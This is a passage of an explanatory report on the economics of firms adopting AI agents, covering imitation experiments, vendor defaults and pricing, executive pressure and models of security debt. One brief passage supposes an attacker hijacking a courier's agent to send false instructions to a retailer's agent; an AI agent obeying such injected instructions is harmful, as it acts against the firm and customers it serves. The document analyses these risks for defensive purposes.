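The two experiments point in opposite directions on market concentration. The EU result fits fear of falling behind, while in Italy firms in concentrated markets responded at least as strongly as the others, though none of the Italian differences is statistically significant. Each slope is a change in plans divided by a change in beliefs, and two of the EU slopes are unreliable because the information did too little to move those groups' beliefs about domestic and foreign firms separately. Economists check for this with a measure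 called the F-statistic, which they like to be above 10. It was 12 for the whole EU sample, which is barely enough, and below 3 for the two groups marked in the table.

Smaller firms responded more in both experiments, the only pattern the two share, but this doesn't settle the question either. A small firm may feel more threatened by its competitors. It may also have more to learn from what others do, because it has nobody to spare for a proper trial and so has less evidence of its own. The weak response to foreign firms is equally ambiguous. A Portuguese builder competes with other Portuguese builders and also learns more from them, because they work under the same laws and for the same kind of customer.

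Menkhoff's design is better suited to separating competition from learning because some firms heard only about the technology and others only about their industry. The price cuts look like a response to competition, since a firm that finds out its advantage is less rare than it thought has a reason to charge less. The optimism among firms without AI looks more like learning, because threatened firms would presumably have become more pessimistic. Both motives probably operate, but the experiments don't show how much of the copying each explains.

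These studies can't isolate the effect of a manager's concern for reputation. A manager who hears that 40% of competitors have adopted AI also learns that a failed AI project would be less embarrassing, and any effect of that would be part of the same slope.

### What executives say about themselves

In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. This is the most quoted evidence that fear drives adoption, and it deserves some weight because chief executives would normally rather say that they invest after careful analysis. But the statement covers technologies in general, and a chief executive could truthfully agree with it because of one small pilot. IBM also sells AI products and advice to the kind of executive it surveyed, so it has an interest in the conclusion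 that everyone is hurrying.

Other survey evidence also shows that adoption has run ahead of results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. About nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. So most of these firms adopted AI for some reason other than their own measured gains. Imitation would explain that, but so would a bet on a technology that is cheap to try and improving quickly.

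Researchers typically survey managers about how much pressure they feel from competitors, then check whether those who report more pressure are more likely to adopt. These studies disagree on whether such pressure matters, and the Italian experiment helps explain why the method works poorly. Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more competitors to adopt were also more likely to plan to use robots and both kinds of AI. Researchers using a conventional survey would have concluded that rivals influence all three decisions. But when the experimenters changed firms' expectations at random, only the plans for robots clearly changed.

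This is probably because a firm in a business where AI is useful both expects its rivals to use AI and plans to use it too, without one causing the other. The method can also miss real pressure. If every manager in an industry feels the same pressure, their ratings barely vary, and the researchers will find no link between pressure and adoption even if the pressure led them all to adopt.

The same problem affects research on how AI spreads between firms. *Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of Emerging Digital Technologies* (2024) studied more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI adoption from firms' websites, repeated the analysis on a representative Swiss survey, and concluded that adoption can be contagious. Unlike the experiments, the study covers adoption that had already happened. But connected firms tend to resemble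 one another, and their connections weren't assigned at random, so they may have adopted AI for similar reasons rather than by copying. Firms also choose what to tell customers on their websites, so some of the apparent contagion may be in how they advertise AI rather than in whether they use it.

### Firms that underestimate their rivals

In the experiments, executives underestimated how many rivals use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hype drives adoption by convincing them that everyone else already has it. In the EU experiment, firms underestimated AI investment by similar firms in their own country by 14 points on average, and their guesses hardly varied between countries where investment was common and countries where it was rare.

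One possible answer is that the samples contain mostly small firms. More than half of the Italian firms had fewer than 50 employees, and more than half of the EU firms had fewer than 15. The owner of a small building company, for example, probably doesn't read consultants' reports on AI. Large companies, where agents are most common, may have quite different beliefs about their rivals, which these averages would not show.

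A firm can also believe that few rivals have adopted AI and still fear those few. The EU firms thought AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, even in countries where the reverse was true. They seem to think of AI as something only a few leaders have. The experiments covered only industry averages, but one admired competitor with a refund agent could worry a shop more than any average.

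Respondents may also have defined adoption more strictly than the survey did. Only 9% of the EU firms described their own use of AI as significant, and another 29% called it moderate. A respondent who counted only serious projects as "investing in AI" would give a low figure for competitors, and that figure might be close to right.

None of this evidence supports the simple hype story, in which the typical firm adopts AI because it overestimates what others are doing. If firms respond to what they believe about rivals and those beliefs are too low, imitation has probably been holding adoption back. It would then speed adoption up as firms learn the truth, or when they mistake a survey of mostly large companies for a description of their own industry.

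### From plans for AI to agents in use

None of the experiments measured the deployment of agents. The German one began in June 2024, the Italian one ran in early 2025, and the EU one covered "AI technologies", which range from sales forecasting to chatbot subscriptions.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that firms respond more to rivals' choices when a technology is mature, because those choices are then a clearer signal. Agents are newer than most of the AI in these surveys, so firms may copy one another less when adopting them. But customers notice a rival's agent more than its AI sales forecasts, so the pressure to match the agent should be stronger, as it seems to be with robots that let a rival produce more cheaply.

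The experiments also collected no data on security controls, so they can't show that firms which copy deploy less carefully. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some firms how many of their competitors run agents, then checking six months later which firms had deployed one, whose login it used and whether anyone had turned on logging. They could tell another group how many competitors restrict what their agents can do. If firms respond to that figure as the Italian manufacturers responded to the figure about robots, imitation could spread controls as well as agents.

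Cullen and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both suggest that governments run information campaigns telling firms how many of their peers have adopted new technologies, as a cheap way to speed up investment. For agents, a campaign that published only the adoption rate would encourage firms to copy the part they can already see, the deployment itself. Adding the share of deployed agents that have a named owner and narrow permissions would cost little more if someone had already collected the figure.

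## How vendors and executives push agents past security review

A firm can end up with an unchecked agent even if it ignores its rivals. A software supplier may add agents to a product the firm already uses, or the chief executive may want one working by September. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent now has 400 employees. It keeps its refund policies in Confluence and its task lists in Jira, both made by Atlassian, and it pays Microsoft for email and office software. Two security staff review any new software before the shop buys it.

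### An agent inside software the shop already has

Vendors pitch agents as an upgrade to software a company already pays for. Atlassian's *Powerful Rovo search, chat, and agents for all*, from April 2025, announced that existing Jira and Confluence subscriptions would soon include Rovo, a set of AI search, chat and agent tools. Customers could use ready-made agents or build their own, with or without code. The announcement ended by inviting readers to watch the company's conference sessions before they "fall into a FOMO spiral" (fear of missing out).

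The shop's security staff review purchases. Because the shop hasn't purchased anything, the agents arrive without a review, although nobody there decided to skip one.

Some agents also come switched on by default. Atlassian's *Activate AI for apps*, a help page for administrators, describes AI as "automatically activated for all apps" on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. According to an earlier help page, *Activate Rovo AI features*, customers couldn't turn Rovo off but could deactivate AI app by app. Under the newer terms in *Manage Rovo access*, everyone in an organisation has access unless an administrator blocks particular apps, though a few apps need extra set-up first. If AI is active in any app on a site, Rovo can use data from every app there. By those terms, a company that blocked Rovo in Confluence but left it on in Jira would still be exposing its Confluence pages to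 Rovo.

A secure default is a setting that is safe unless the customer deliberately changes it. Rovo does the opposite, because a customer that wants less AI has to notice the change and then act.

Atlassian's Rovo search respects existing permissions, so employees see only documents they could already open. Without an approved AI tool, staff may paste company data into an unapproved one, which is probably worse. In many firms, though, people can open far more than they need. This did little harm for years because finding anything was tedious, but a good search tool removes that protection.

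The billing also favours continued use. Each plan includes a monthly AI allowance. When a customer exhausts it, Atlassian by default keeps the features running and charges for the extra use, up to any cap an administrator has set. If the features stopped instead, the customer would have to ask which agent had used up the allowance.

### Paying extra for the controls

On 1 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) put on general sale Agent 365, a product for finding, monitoring and restricting a company's agents. Microsoft told customers that agents were "already in your environment" and often outside the control of the people accountable for risk. The product cost $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, or $54,000 a year if 300 of the shop's employees use them.

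According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), an ordinary cloud subscription already covers an identity for each agent, a registry of agents, audit logs, and the power to block or delete an agent. If the shop used these, its refund agent would have three of the seven controls it should have. The paid licence adds deeper monitoring and security features, including Conditional Access for agents, which lets an administrator set the conditions under which an agent may reach company systems. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the wording changed in August from "will require" a licence to "requires" one.

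In the comments on an event that Emily_Perina (2026) posted on Microsoft's community site, a customer asked what would happen to its agents without the licence. A Microsoft employee replied that the agents would still run, but that the customer would lose the governance, security and advanced management features. A firm that postpones buying the licence can therefore keep running its agents without those controls.

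Microsoft also sells Agent 365 in a bundle, Microsoft 365 E7, with its office software, security tools and AI assistant, Copilot. It told resellers that the bundle "simplifies the upgrade path". Bundling speeds up deployment, because a finance director who has paid for 400 Copilot licences will want to see people using them. But a firm that buys the bundle to get Copilot also gets the agent controls, which it might never have bought separately.

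### Why a vendor ships first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson argued that insecure software owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad engineering. Software markets tend to have one or two big winners because the first copy of a program may cost millions and the next almost nothing, the program becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch. Getting in early therefore matters more than getting everything right. Anderson called the resulting philosophy of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 perfectly rational.

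Competing vendors also have to attract the developers who build add-ons, and strict security makes those developers' work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with such wide privileges that the controls hardly mattered. Agent vendors similarly compete on how many systems their agents can reach. Atlassian advertised more than 50 connections to its own and other companies' products. If an administrator had to approve each permission on each connection, fewer customers would use the connections.

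So the vendor leaves the work of narrowing permissions to its customers, who do it less efficiently. Suppose Atlassian could work out narrow default permissions for a new agent in 1,000 hours. If 10,000 customers each spent ten hours doing it themselves, the total would be 100,000 hours, and in practice many won't do it at all. The vendor still benefits, because it saves the 1,000 hours and launches sooner.

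Customers often can't punish careless vendors because they can't tell which ones are careless. Anderson explained this problem using the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose a careful agent is worth £30,000 a year to a shop, a careless one is worth £10,000, and half the agents on sale are careful. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £20,000. If the careful agent costs £25,000 a year to provide, its maker withdraws it, and only the careless ones remain.

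Anderson's paper also offers an unflattering explanation for charging extra for controls. The French economist Jules Dupuit observed in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs, though roofs were cheap, so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. The comparison fits Microsoft only partly, because every customer gets identities and logs. A kinder explanation is that some controls came late because few people knew in 2024 what agents would need.

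Agents also differ from the software Anderson had in mind because the Model Context Protocol is open. A connection built for one vendor's agent can often serve another's, which makes switching easier and a head start less valuable. But an open protocol doesn't move the shop's documents, staff accounts and contracts, which are all with its current suppliers.

Sales targets turn this race into pressure on particular customers. Holmes (2025) reported in *Microsoft Lowers Sales Staff's Growth Targets For Newer AI Software*, citing two salespeople in the company's cloud unit, that many staff had missed their growth goals for certain AI products in the year to June 2025. Microsoft was therefore already pushing these products about ten months before Agent 365 went on general sale. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*, fewer than 20% of salespeople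 in one US unit reached a 50% growth target for Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. Microsoft denied cutting its overall targets and said the report had confused growth with quotas. Either way, salespeople pushed hard, and most customers in that unit bought less than Microsoft wanted. To sell an agent to a firm, a vendor usually also needs someone inside who wants it.

### From the chief executive's order to a launch date

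The shop's chief executive decides that agents should handle most refund emails by the end of September. Chief executives increasingly make such decisions. In *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a survey by BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, 72% of 640 chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

Executives push agents past security review partly because they fear for their jobs. Half of the chief executives BCG surveyed said their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. In a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to companies, 61% of executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead the AI transition (CIO Dive, 2026). Neither result directly shows pressure to deploy quickly, since executives could also lose their jobs over a breach, but the board would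 notice a missed launch much sooner.

When BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI, only a minority said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind: 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States, 20% in Japan and 3% in India. In every region, more were confident that AI would pay off. Chief executives may prefer to sound confident, so the true figures for pressure could be higher, but most of those surveyed at least believe they have a better reason to invest than imitation.

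The order changes as it passes down the company. The operations director turns "most refund emails" into a target of 60% handled without a human. Every refund a clerk confirms counts against that target, so the easiest way for the support manager to reach 60% would be to raise the approval threshold from £100 to £500. Nobody has told the manager to weaken a control, and the manager may not think of the approval step as one.

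The number of agents can also overwhelm reviewers. The companies in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than now. That is about 460 new agents in a year, or nine a week. If each review takes one person a week, a company needs nine full-time reviewers for the new agents alone. With only two, it can approve most agents without review, make teams wait for months, or review only the riskiest agents.

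### The pilot that never launches

The support manager starts with a pilot in which the agent uses the manager's own login to read 50 emails a day and drafts replies for a clerk to send. This is a sensible start, and the security staff agree that it needs no full review. After a month the agent sends routine replies itself. Then it issues refunds under £20, then under £200, and by August it reads every email the shop receives. Because there was never a launch, nobody has reviewed the agent in its current form.

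INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, uses the term "autonomy creep" for companies widening an agent's permissions a little at a time, often without checking the combined permissions. A capability added for one task becomes available for all the agent's tasks, so an attacker who compromises the agent can use every permission it has accumulated.

Most pilots don't get that far. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production, partly because companies can't justify the cost. Abandoned pilots may still leave a security gap, and SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) describes a study for the security company Cequence that included them among the risks. If the shop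 gives up on its agent, the manager has to remember to revoke the agent's access, with no deadline for doing so.

Strict review also causes problems, because if security staff make every team wait three months, some employees will run a shadow agent on their own laptops. Microsoft named two that people install this way, OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and Claude Code, a coding agent. More than two-thirds of the technology executives in the IBM Institute for Business Value survey said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 68% saw at least some unsanctioned use of AI, though a single employee with an unapproved chatbot would count. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins, warns that blocking such tools only leads employees to hide them more.

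### Who gains from speed and who answers for a breach

The support manager gets the credit if the refund agent launches in September, but the head of security has to explain what went wrong if it leaks customers' addresses. Anderson argued that problems follow when the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. His example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

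The shop's arrangement resembles the British one, since the manager who chooses the agent's permissions won't be held responsible for what those permissions allow. This seems to be common. IBM (2026) reported from the same survey that two-thirds of technology leaders are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. In Okta's survey, 20% of organisations left each agent to be managed case by case by the team that deployed it. Only 31% of Okta's security executives felt fully aligned with their board and senior colleagues on how much AI risk to accept. The figure for the United States was 12%, but that is about five people out of 43.

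In Okta's survey, 48% of organisations put innovation ahead of security. Among those just beginning to discover what AI they had, 61% did. The split in incentives could explain this, but so could firms with less to lose choosing to be less careful.

### How much the surveys of pressure prove

Several surveys from 2026 seem to show this pressure across whole industries. TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) and Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) describe companies adopting AI before their safeguards are ready. Avner's *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (2026) describes security chiefs slowing the adoption of agents.

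| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, March 2026 | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers | 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns | Security for AI systems |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, June 2026 | 2,000 senior technology executives, at organisations with average revenue of $14.4 billion | 80% had transformation mandates from the chief executive; 11% were fully prepared for the next year's agents | AI, cloud services and consulting |
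| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik, June 2026 | 804 executives at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, all running agents | 90% were deploying agents faster than security teams could evaluate or govern them | Tools that monitor agents and undo their mistakes |
| Avner for Apono, February 2026 | 250 senior security professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees | 98% said concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed them | Access management for people and agents |

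TrendAI's survey question was broader than its headline. *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a fuller wording for the Australian part of the survey, which asked about AI initiatives that posed "potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI project poses a potential compliance risk. The result also covers AI in general, and the 67% of respondents includes anyone who felt pressure once and refused. TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026) then reports the figure as 67% of "organizations", although the survey covered individuals.

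One in seven called their concerns "extreme" and said others had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. It isn't clear whether that is one in seven of all respondents (about 530 people) or of those who felt pressured (about 350). Either way, hundreds of people saw a decision they thought dangerous go ahead. But the answer combines pressure from competitors with demand inside the company, so we can't tell from it how many were copying other companies.

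Trend Micro had published much the same complaint before agents existed. For its *90% of IT Decision Makers Believe Organizations Compromise on Cybersecurity* (2021), the research firm Sapio interviewed 5,321 people at companies with more than 250 employees. Of the IT decision-makers, 90% said their business would compromise on security for the sake of digital transformation, productivity or other goals, and 82% had felt pressured to play down cyber risks to their board. Sapio also ran the 2026 survey, but the questions differ, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether the pressure has risen or fallen. Agents didn't create this pressure, but they may have made giving in to it more dangerous.

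The Economist Enterprise result has a different weakness, because the survey covered only firms that already had agents running and so left out any whose security review had stopped them. Respondents were also business decision-makers at vice-president level or above, and many may not know how long a security review takes. The press release cites competitive pressure as the reason deployment is outrunning review, but the 90% figure doesn't measure the cause. Rubrik, which supported the research, sells ways to recover from agents' mistakes, and the survey also found that just 30% of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to undo agents' actions.

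In IBM's survey, 80% of respondents were under a "transformation mandate" and 11% were fully prepared, so at least 69% had a mandate and were less than fully prepared. But the mandate is an order to change the business with AI, not to skip review, and the respondents outside the 11% include those who were mostly prepared. IBM also found that organisations with controls built into their systems ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual review. IBM suggests that controls speed up deployment, and they may. But a company with thousands of agents also has more reason to automate its controls, and IBM cautions that the associations it found don't prove causation.

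Apono's 98% combines the 21% of respondents who reported significant delays or reduced scope with the 77% who reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, so a project that gained one extra review meeting counts the same as one that lost half its scope. The respondents were security professionals assessing their own work. All 250 agreed that attacks on agent workflows would be more damaging than traditional cyberattacks, so the question probably left little room for disagreement. Apono, now part of the password company 1Password, sells the access controls that it says companies need before they move faster.

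In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers also said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, which gives some support to the direction of Apono's result. Apono's result is also compatible with the Economist Enterprise result. If the shop's security staff add a two-week review and stop the agent from changing customers' bank details, they have slowed and narrowed its deployment. But if the review needed six weeks, the shop has still deployed the agent faster than they could evaluate it, so both surveys would count the same launch.

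After discounting for the surveys' wording and sponsors, it seems safe to say that in large companies pressure from above is common, security staff push back, and they often get less time than they want. The four surveys don't show how often this leaves an agent without a control it should have, because none of them followed a single agent through review. The evidence about vendors is better, since anyone can read their terms. Under those terms, vendors supply the agents first and bill for some of the controls later.

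## How security debt builds up

A firm that launches an agent without security controls and adds them the following month takes a small risk for a short time. But if its security staff are busy with the next launch by then, the gaps stay open and the new launch adds more. Software engineers have compared this kind of postponed work to debt since 1992.

### From unfinished code to unfixed flaws

The comparison comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which likens shipping first-time code to going into debt. Cunningham was a programmer on a small team that wrote software for managing short-term investments. Customers get a working product sooner, and the programmers repay the debt by rewriting the code. Until they do, every minute they spend on the not-quite-right version counts as interest. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid it promptly,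 but that a large debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Later researchers defined the terms more precisely and applied them to security. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) defines the principal as the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest as the extra effort of repaying the debt. For an agent, the principal is the cost of closing its control gaps. The interest must include expected losses as well as extra work, because an open gap can cost money even if nobody works on the agent again.

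*What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) and *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) look for security problems in notes where programmers admit to taking a shortcut. This method only works if somebody knew about the shortcut and wrote it down. A support manager who launches a refund agent that uses an employee's login probably leaves no such note.

The most widely quoted measure comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing software flaws. It defines security debt as known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year. The table combines figures from Veracode (2024) and the company's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which draws on scans of 1.6 million applications.

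| Share with debt | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with any security debt | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Applications with any security debt | 42% | 42% | 49% |
| Organisations with critical security debt | 46% | 50% | 60% |

The 2024 release counted all severe flaws as "critical", while the 2026 report counts only severe flaws that attackers are likely to exploit. The first row exaggerates the problem, because a firm with one old flaw counts the same as a firm with thousands. The second row is more informative, though it may have risen partly because firms test more of their software and so find more flaws, as Veracode acknowledges. But the share of applications with any flaw fell slightly, from 80% to 78%, so slow repair probably matters more than worse code.

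Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days. If firms kept fixing the rest at that rate, about 35% would still be open after one year, 12% after two and less than 1% after five. Veracode found that the actual shares were 42%, 28% and 10%. Flaws that stay open past the first few months tend to stay open for years, either because teams fix the easy ones first or because nobody maintains the application any more. Flaws in third-party code last longer, with half still open after 358 days. Third-party code accounts for only 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt, which is worrying for firms whose agents depend on other companies' MCP servers.

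Veracode's definition doesn't suit agents well. An agent that a firm launched in September 2026 with no logs and no owner can't have security debt by this measure until September 2027. A code scanner also won't detect that nobody is responsible for the agent. Counting control gaps from the day of launch avoids both problems, but someone has to check each agent for missing controls.

### Debt in systems built from agents

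Several papers from 2026 extend the idea to AI. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and found 31 types of debt, which they linked to twelve security vulnerabilities and six safety hazards. They describe many of these as latent, meaning nobody notices them until something fails. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), the same group worked out what each type would look like in an agent. Bad data, for example, could become a corrupted memory that the agent consults in later tasks. The group reasoned by analogy from older AI systems, so the paper suggests what to look for in agents but can't show how common each type is.

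In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) distinguish agentic technical debt from the "stochastic tax". Agentic technical debt is the liability that builds up when a team patches together prompts, tools, memory and policies faster than it can check them. The stochastic tax is the running cost of keeping an unpredictable system within acceptable bounds, including monitoring, retries and human review. Debt raises the tax, but a firm with no debt still pays some, because the same agent can take different steps in response to the same email on different days.

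One example from Hydari and colleagues is the prompt cascade. A team adds "be polite" to the agent's instructions, then "do not promise refunds", then a rule about formatting, until nobody will edit the text for fear of breaking something. Hydari and colleagues recommend moving some of these rules into ordinary program checks, like a refund limit that the payment system enforces.

### A loan that nobody agreed to

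The software developer Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, sorts technical debts by whether the team took them on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Cunningham's debt was deliberate and prudent. A company that borrows from a bank knows how much it has borrowed and on what terms, but it often takes on a control gap without knowing, because the manager who launched the agent never learned that the control existed. The customers whose addresses the agent can read are in some ways the lenders, though nobody asked for their consent.

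No one tells a firm how much security debt it has. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* describes security debt as work that has been left undone through several planning cycles. Each postponement may be reasonable, since there is usually more urgent work that month, but the firm can end up with a large debt that no one decided to take on.

Security debt also does its harm less steadily than messy code, which slows programmers down a little every day and so gives them a constant reason to clean it up. Giving an agent unlimited refund permissions costs nothing until somebody exploits them, and then the firm may take years' worth of losses in an afternoon. A manager who sees no losses for a year could easily conclude that the gap is harmless.

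### Counting the gaps month by month

The simplest model of how the debt grows is:

*gaps next month = gaps this month + (new agents × gaps per agent) − gaps closed*

As an illustration, suppose a retailer launches ten agents a month, each with four security gaps, and its security staff close 25 gaps a month. Every month 40 gaps open and 25 close, so the backlog grows by 15 and reaches 180 after a year. If the retailer doubles its launches from the seventh month, the backlog grows by 55 a month from then on and reaches 420 by the end of the year. It has then launched 50% more agents than in the first case but has more than twice the security debt.

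| What the retailer does | Gaps after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches ten agents a month throughout | 90 | 180 | 360 |
| Doubles launches from month seven | 90 | 420 | 1,080 |
| Doubles launches and closes twice as many gaps from month seven | 90 | 270 | 630 |
| Doubles launches from month seven, but every agent has only two gaps | 0 | 90 | 270 |

The retailer was falling behind before it hired more security staff, so expanding that staff in line with launches doesn't stop the debt from growing. Halving the number of security gaps per agent works better, and needs no extra staff if the vendor's default settings are safer.

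The model assumes that staff close a fixed number of gaps each month. If they closed a fixed share of the open gaps, the debt would eventually level off. At 10% a month, the retailer that launches ten agents a month would approach 400 gaps, where 40 open and 40 close each month. Veracode argues that backlogs inevitably grow when firms find flaws faster than they fix them, but it reports fixing capacity as a share, about 10% of flaws a month for the median organisation. Whether the debt levels off depends on whether firms assign more staff as the backlog grows. Most firms probably assign somewhat more, but not in proportion.

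### When deploying first pays

Suppose each open gap has a 0.2% chance a month of leading to a $100,000 loss. The interest on each gap then averages $200 a month, or $800 for an agent with four gaps. The retailer with 180 gaps loses an average of $36,000 a month, and the one with 420 loses $84,000.

These are averages, and most teams never experience them. An agent with four gaps has about a 91% chance of getting through its first year without a loss. If ten teams deployed such an agent, nine could report that nothing went wrong, even though all ten took the same risk.

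Deploying an agent before its security controls are ready can be worth it. If waiting for the controls would delay the agent by two months, and the agent saves $3,000 a month, waiting forfeits $6,000. Deploying first is worth it if the total interest on the security debt stays below $6,000, which at $800 a month means closing the gaps within 7.5 months. This assumes that the controls cost the same to add before or after launch. They often cost more afterwards, because other people have come to rely on how the agent works. If adding them late costs an extra $2,000, the limit falls to five months.

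Whether the firm meets the limit depends on how many gaps are already waiting to be closed. If staff close the oldest gaps first, a new agent's gaps wait about seven months when 180 others are ahead of them, which is just within the limit. When 420 are ahead, they wait almost 17 months. Each team that deploys early therefore makes early deployment less worthwhile for later teams, and no team has a reason to take this into account.

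### Losses that fall on other people

So far the retailer has paid for all the losses its agent causes. But if the agent leaks customers' addresses, some of the cost falls on the customers, who may have to deal with fraud. Suppose customers bear half of the expected losses. The retailer's own interest falls to $400 a month, so it will tolerate open gaps for 15 months instead of 7.5. If it closes them after a year, the expected losses total $9,600 and the gain is $6,000. The retailer still comes out $1,200 ahead, because its customers bear $4,800 of the losses.

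One firm's poor security can cause losses at other firms, which economists call an externality. This can weaken a careful firm's reason to invest in security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this with airlines that check their own passengers' luggage but accept bags transferred from other airlines without checking them. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb that another airline missed.

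The same could happen if the retailer's agent exchanges messages with a courier's agent and an attacker hijacks the courier's agent to send false instructions. In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, a loss costs 1,000 and protection costs 185. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a loss that starts with itself and a 10% chance of a loss that spreads from an unprotected partner. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

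| | Partner protects itself | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | 185 | 285 |
| Firm doesn't | 200 | 280 |

If the partner protects itself, the firm saves 15 by doing the same. If the partner doesn't, protection costs the firm 5 more than it saves, because the loss may still come through the partner. So either both firms protect themselves or neither does, and they can get stuck unprotected although both would be 95 better off protected. The same strategic complementarity that makes firms match their rivals' agents applies here to controls. Kunreuther and Heal point out that once enough firms invest in protection, the rest may follow.

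Their result depends on two losses being no worse than one. This makes sense for a plane, which a second bomb can't destroy again. It fits a customer database less well, because two leaks of different records probably do more harm than one. If the losses added up, protection would save the firm 200 whatever its partner did, so it would always be worth its cost of 185. The partner's carelessness would still hurt the firm, but would no longer discourage it from protecting itself.

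### How much security is worth buying

Even a firm that bore every loss itself would leave some gaps open, because closing the last few can cost more than they are likely to lose. The standard model of this choice is by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has some information to protect, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success to *S(z, v)*, so the firm chooses *z* to maximise

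*[v − S(z, v)]L − z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Suppose *L* is $400,000 and *v* is 50%, so the expected loss is $200,000. If spending $100,000 would halve that loss, the firm would save only as much as it spent. With one of the curves in the paper, the best amount to spend is about $41,000, which lowers the expected loss by about $59,000, for a net gain of about $17,000. The firm should accept the remaining expected loss of about $141,000.

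Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. In the second family, each extra dollar lowers the risk by the same proportion, so *S = ve*<sup>−*kz*</sup> for some *k*, and the best amount is *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. Dividing this by the expected loss *vL* gives ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x = kvL*. This ratio is never larger than 1/*e*. The firm spends the largest share when security works moderately well, because a little is enough when it works very well and it isn't worth buying when it works badly.

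In this second family, *k* shrinks as the information becomes more vulnerable, so protecting the most exposed systems can be a waste of money. With the paper's figures and an *L* of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is above about 70%. A company might apply this reasoning to an agent that reads email from strangers all day. But it would only justify not spending on controls that barely work, and the company could still deny the agent access to anything valuable.

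The 37% figure is a ceiling, not a recommended budget, and it depends on the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every curve that met their basic conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. Some curves that meet the conditions justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and relaxing the conditions slightly raises this to nearly 100%. This is possible because some risks disappear completely once a firm spends enough. If each dollar removes the same amount of risk until none is left, and removing all of it costs a little less than the expected loss, the firm should pay to remove all of it. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% rule to many other curves, so Willemson's cases are exceptions.

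But the exceptions may be common for agents. A refund limit achieves nothing until it is complete, and then it removes nearly all the large losses the agent could cause through refunds. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm has no fixed costs for new security measures, faces a single threat, is risk-neutral and couldn't suffer a catastrophic loss. They left out conflicts between senior managers and the head of security. The model covers one period, so it can show how much debt is worth carrying but not how the debt grows.

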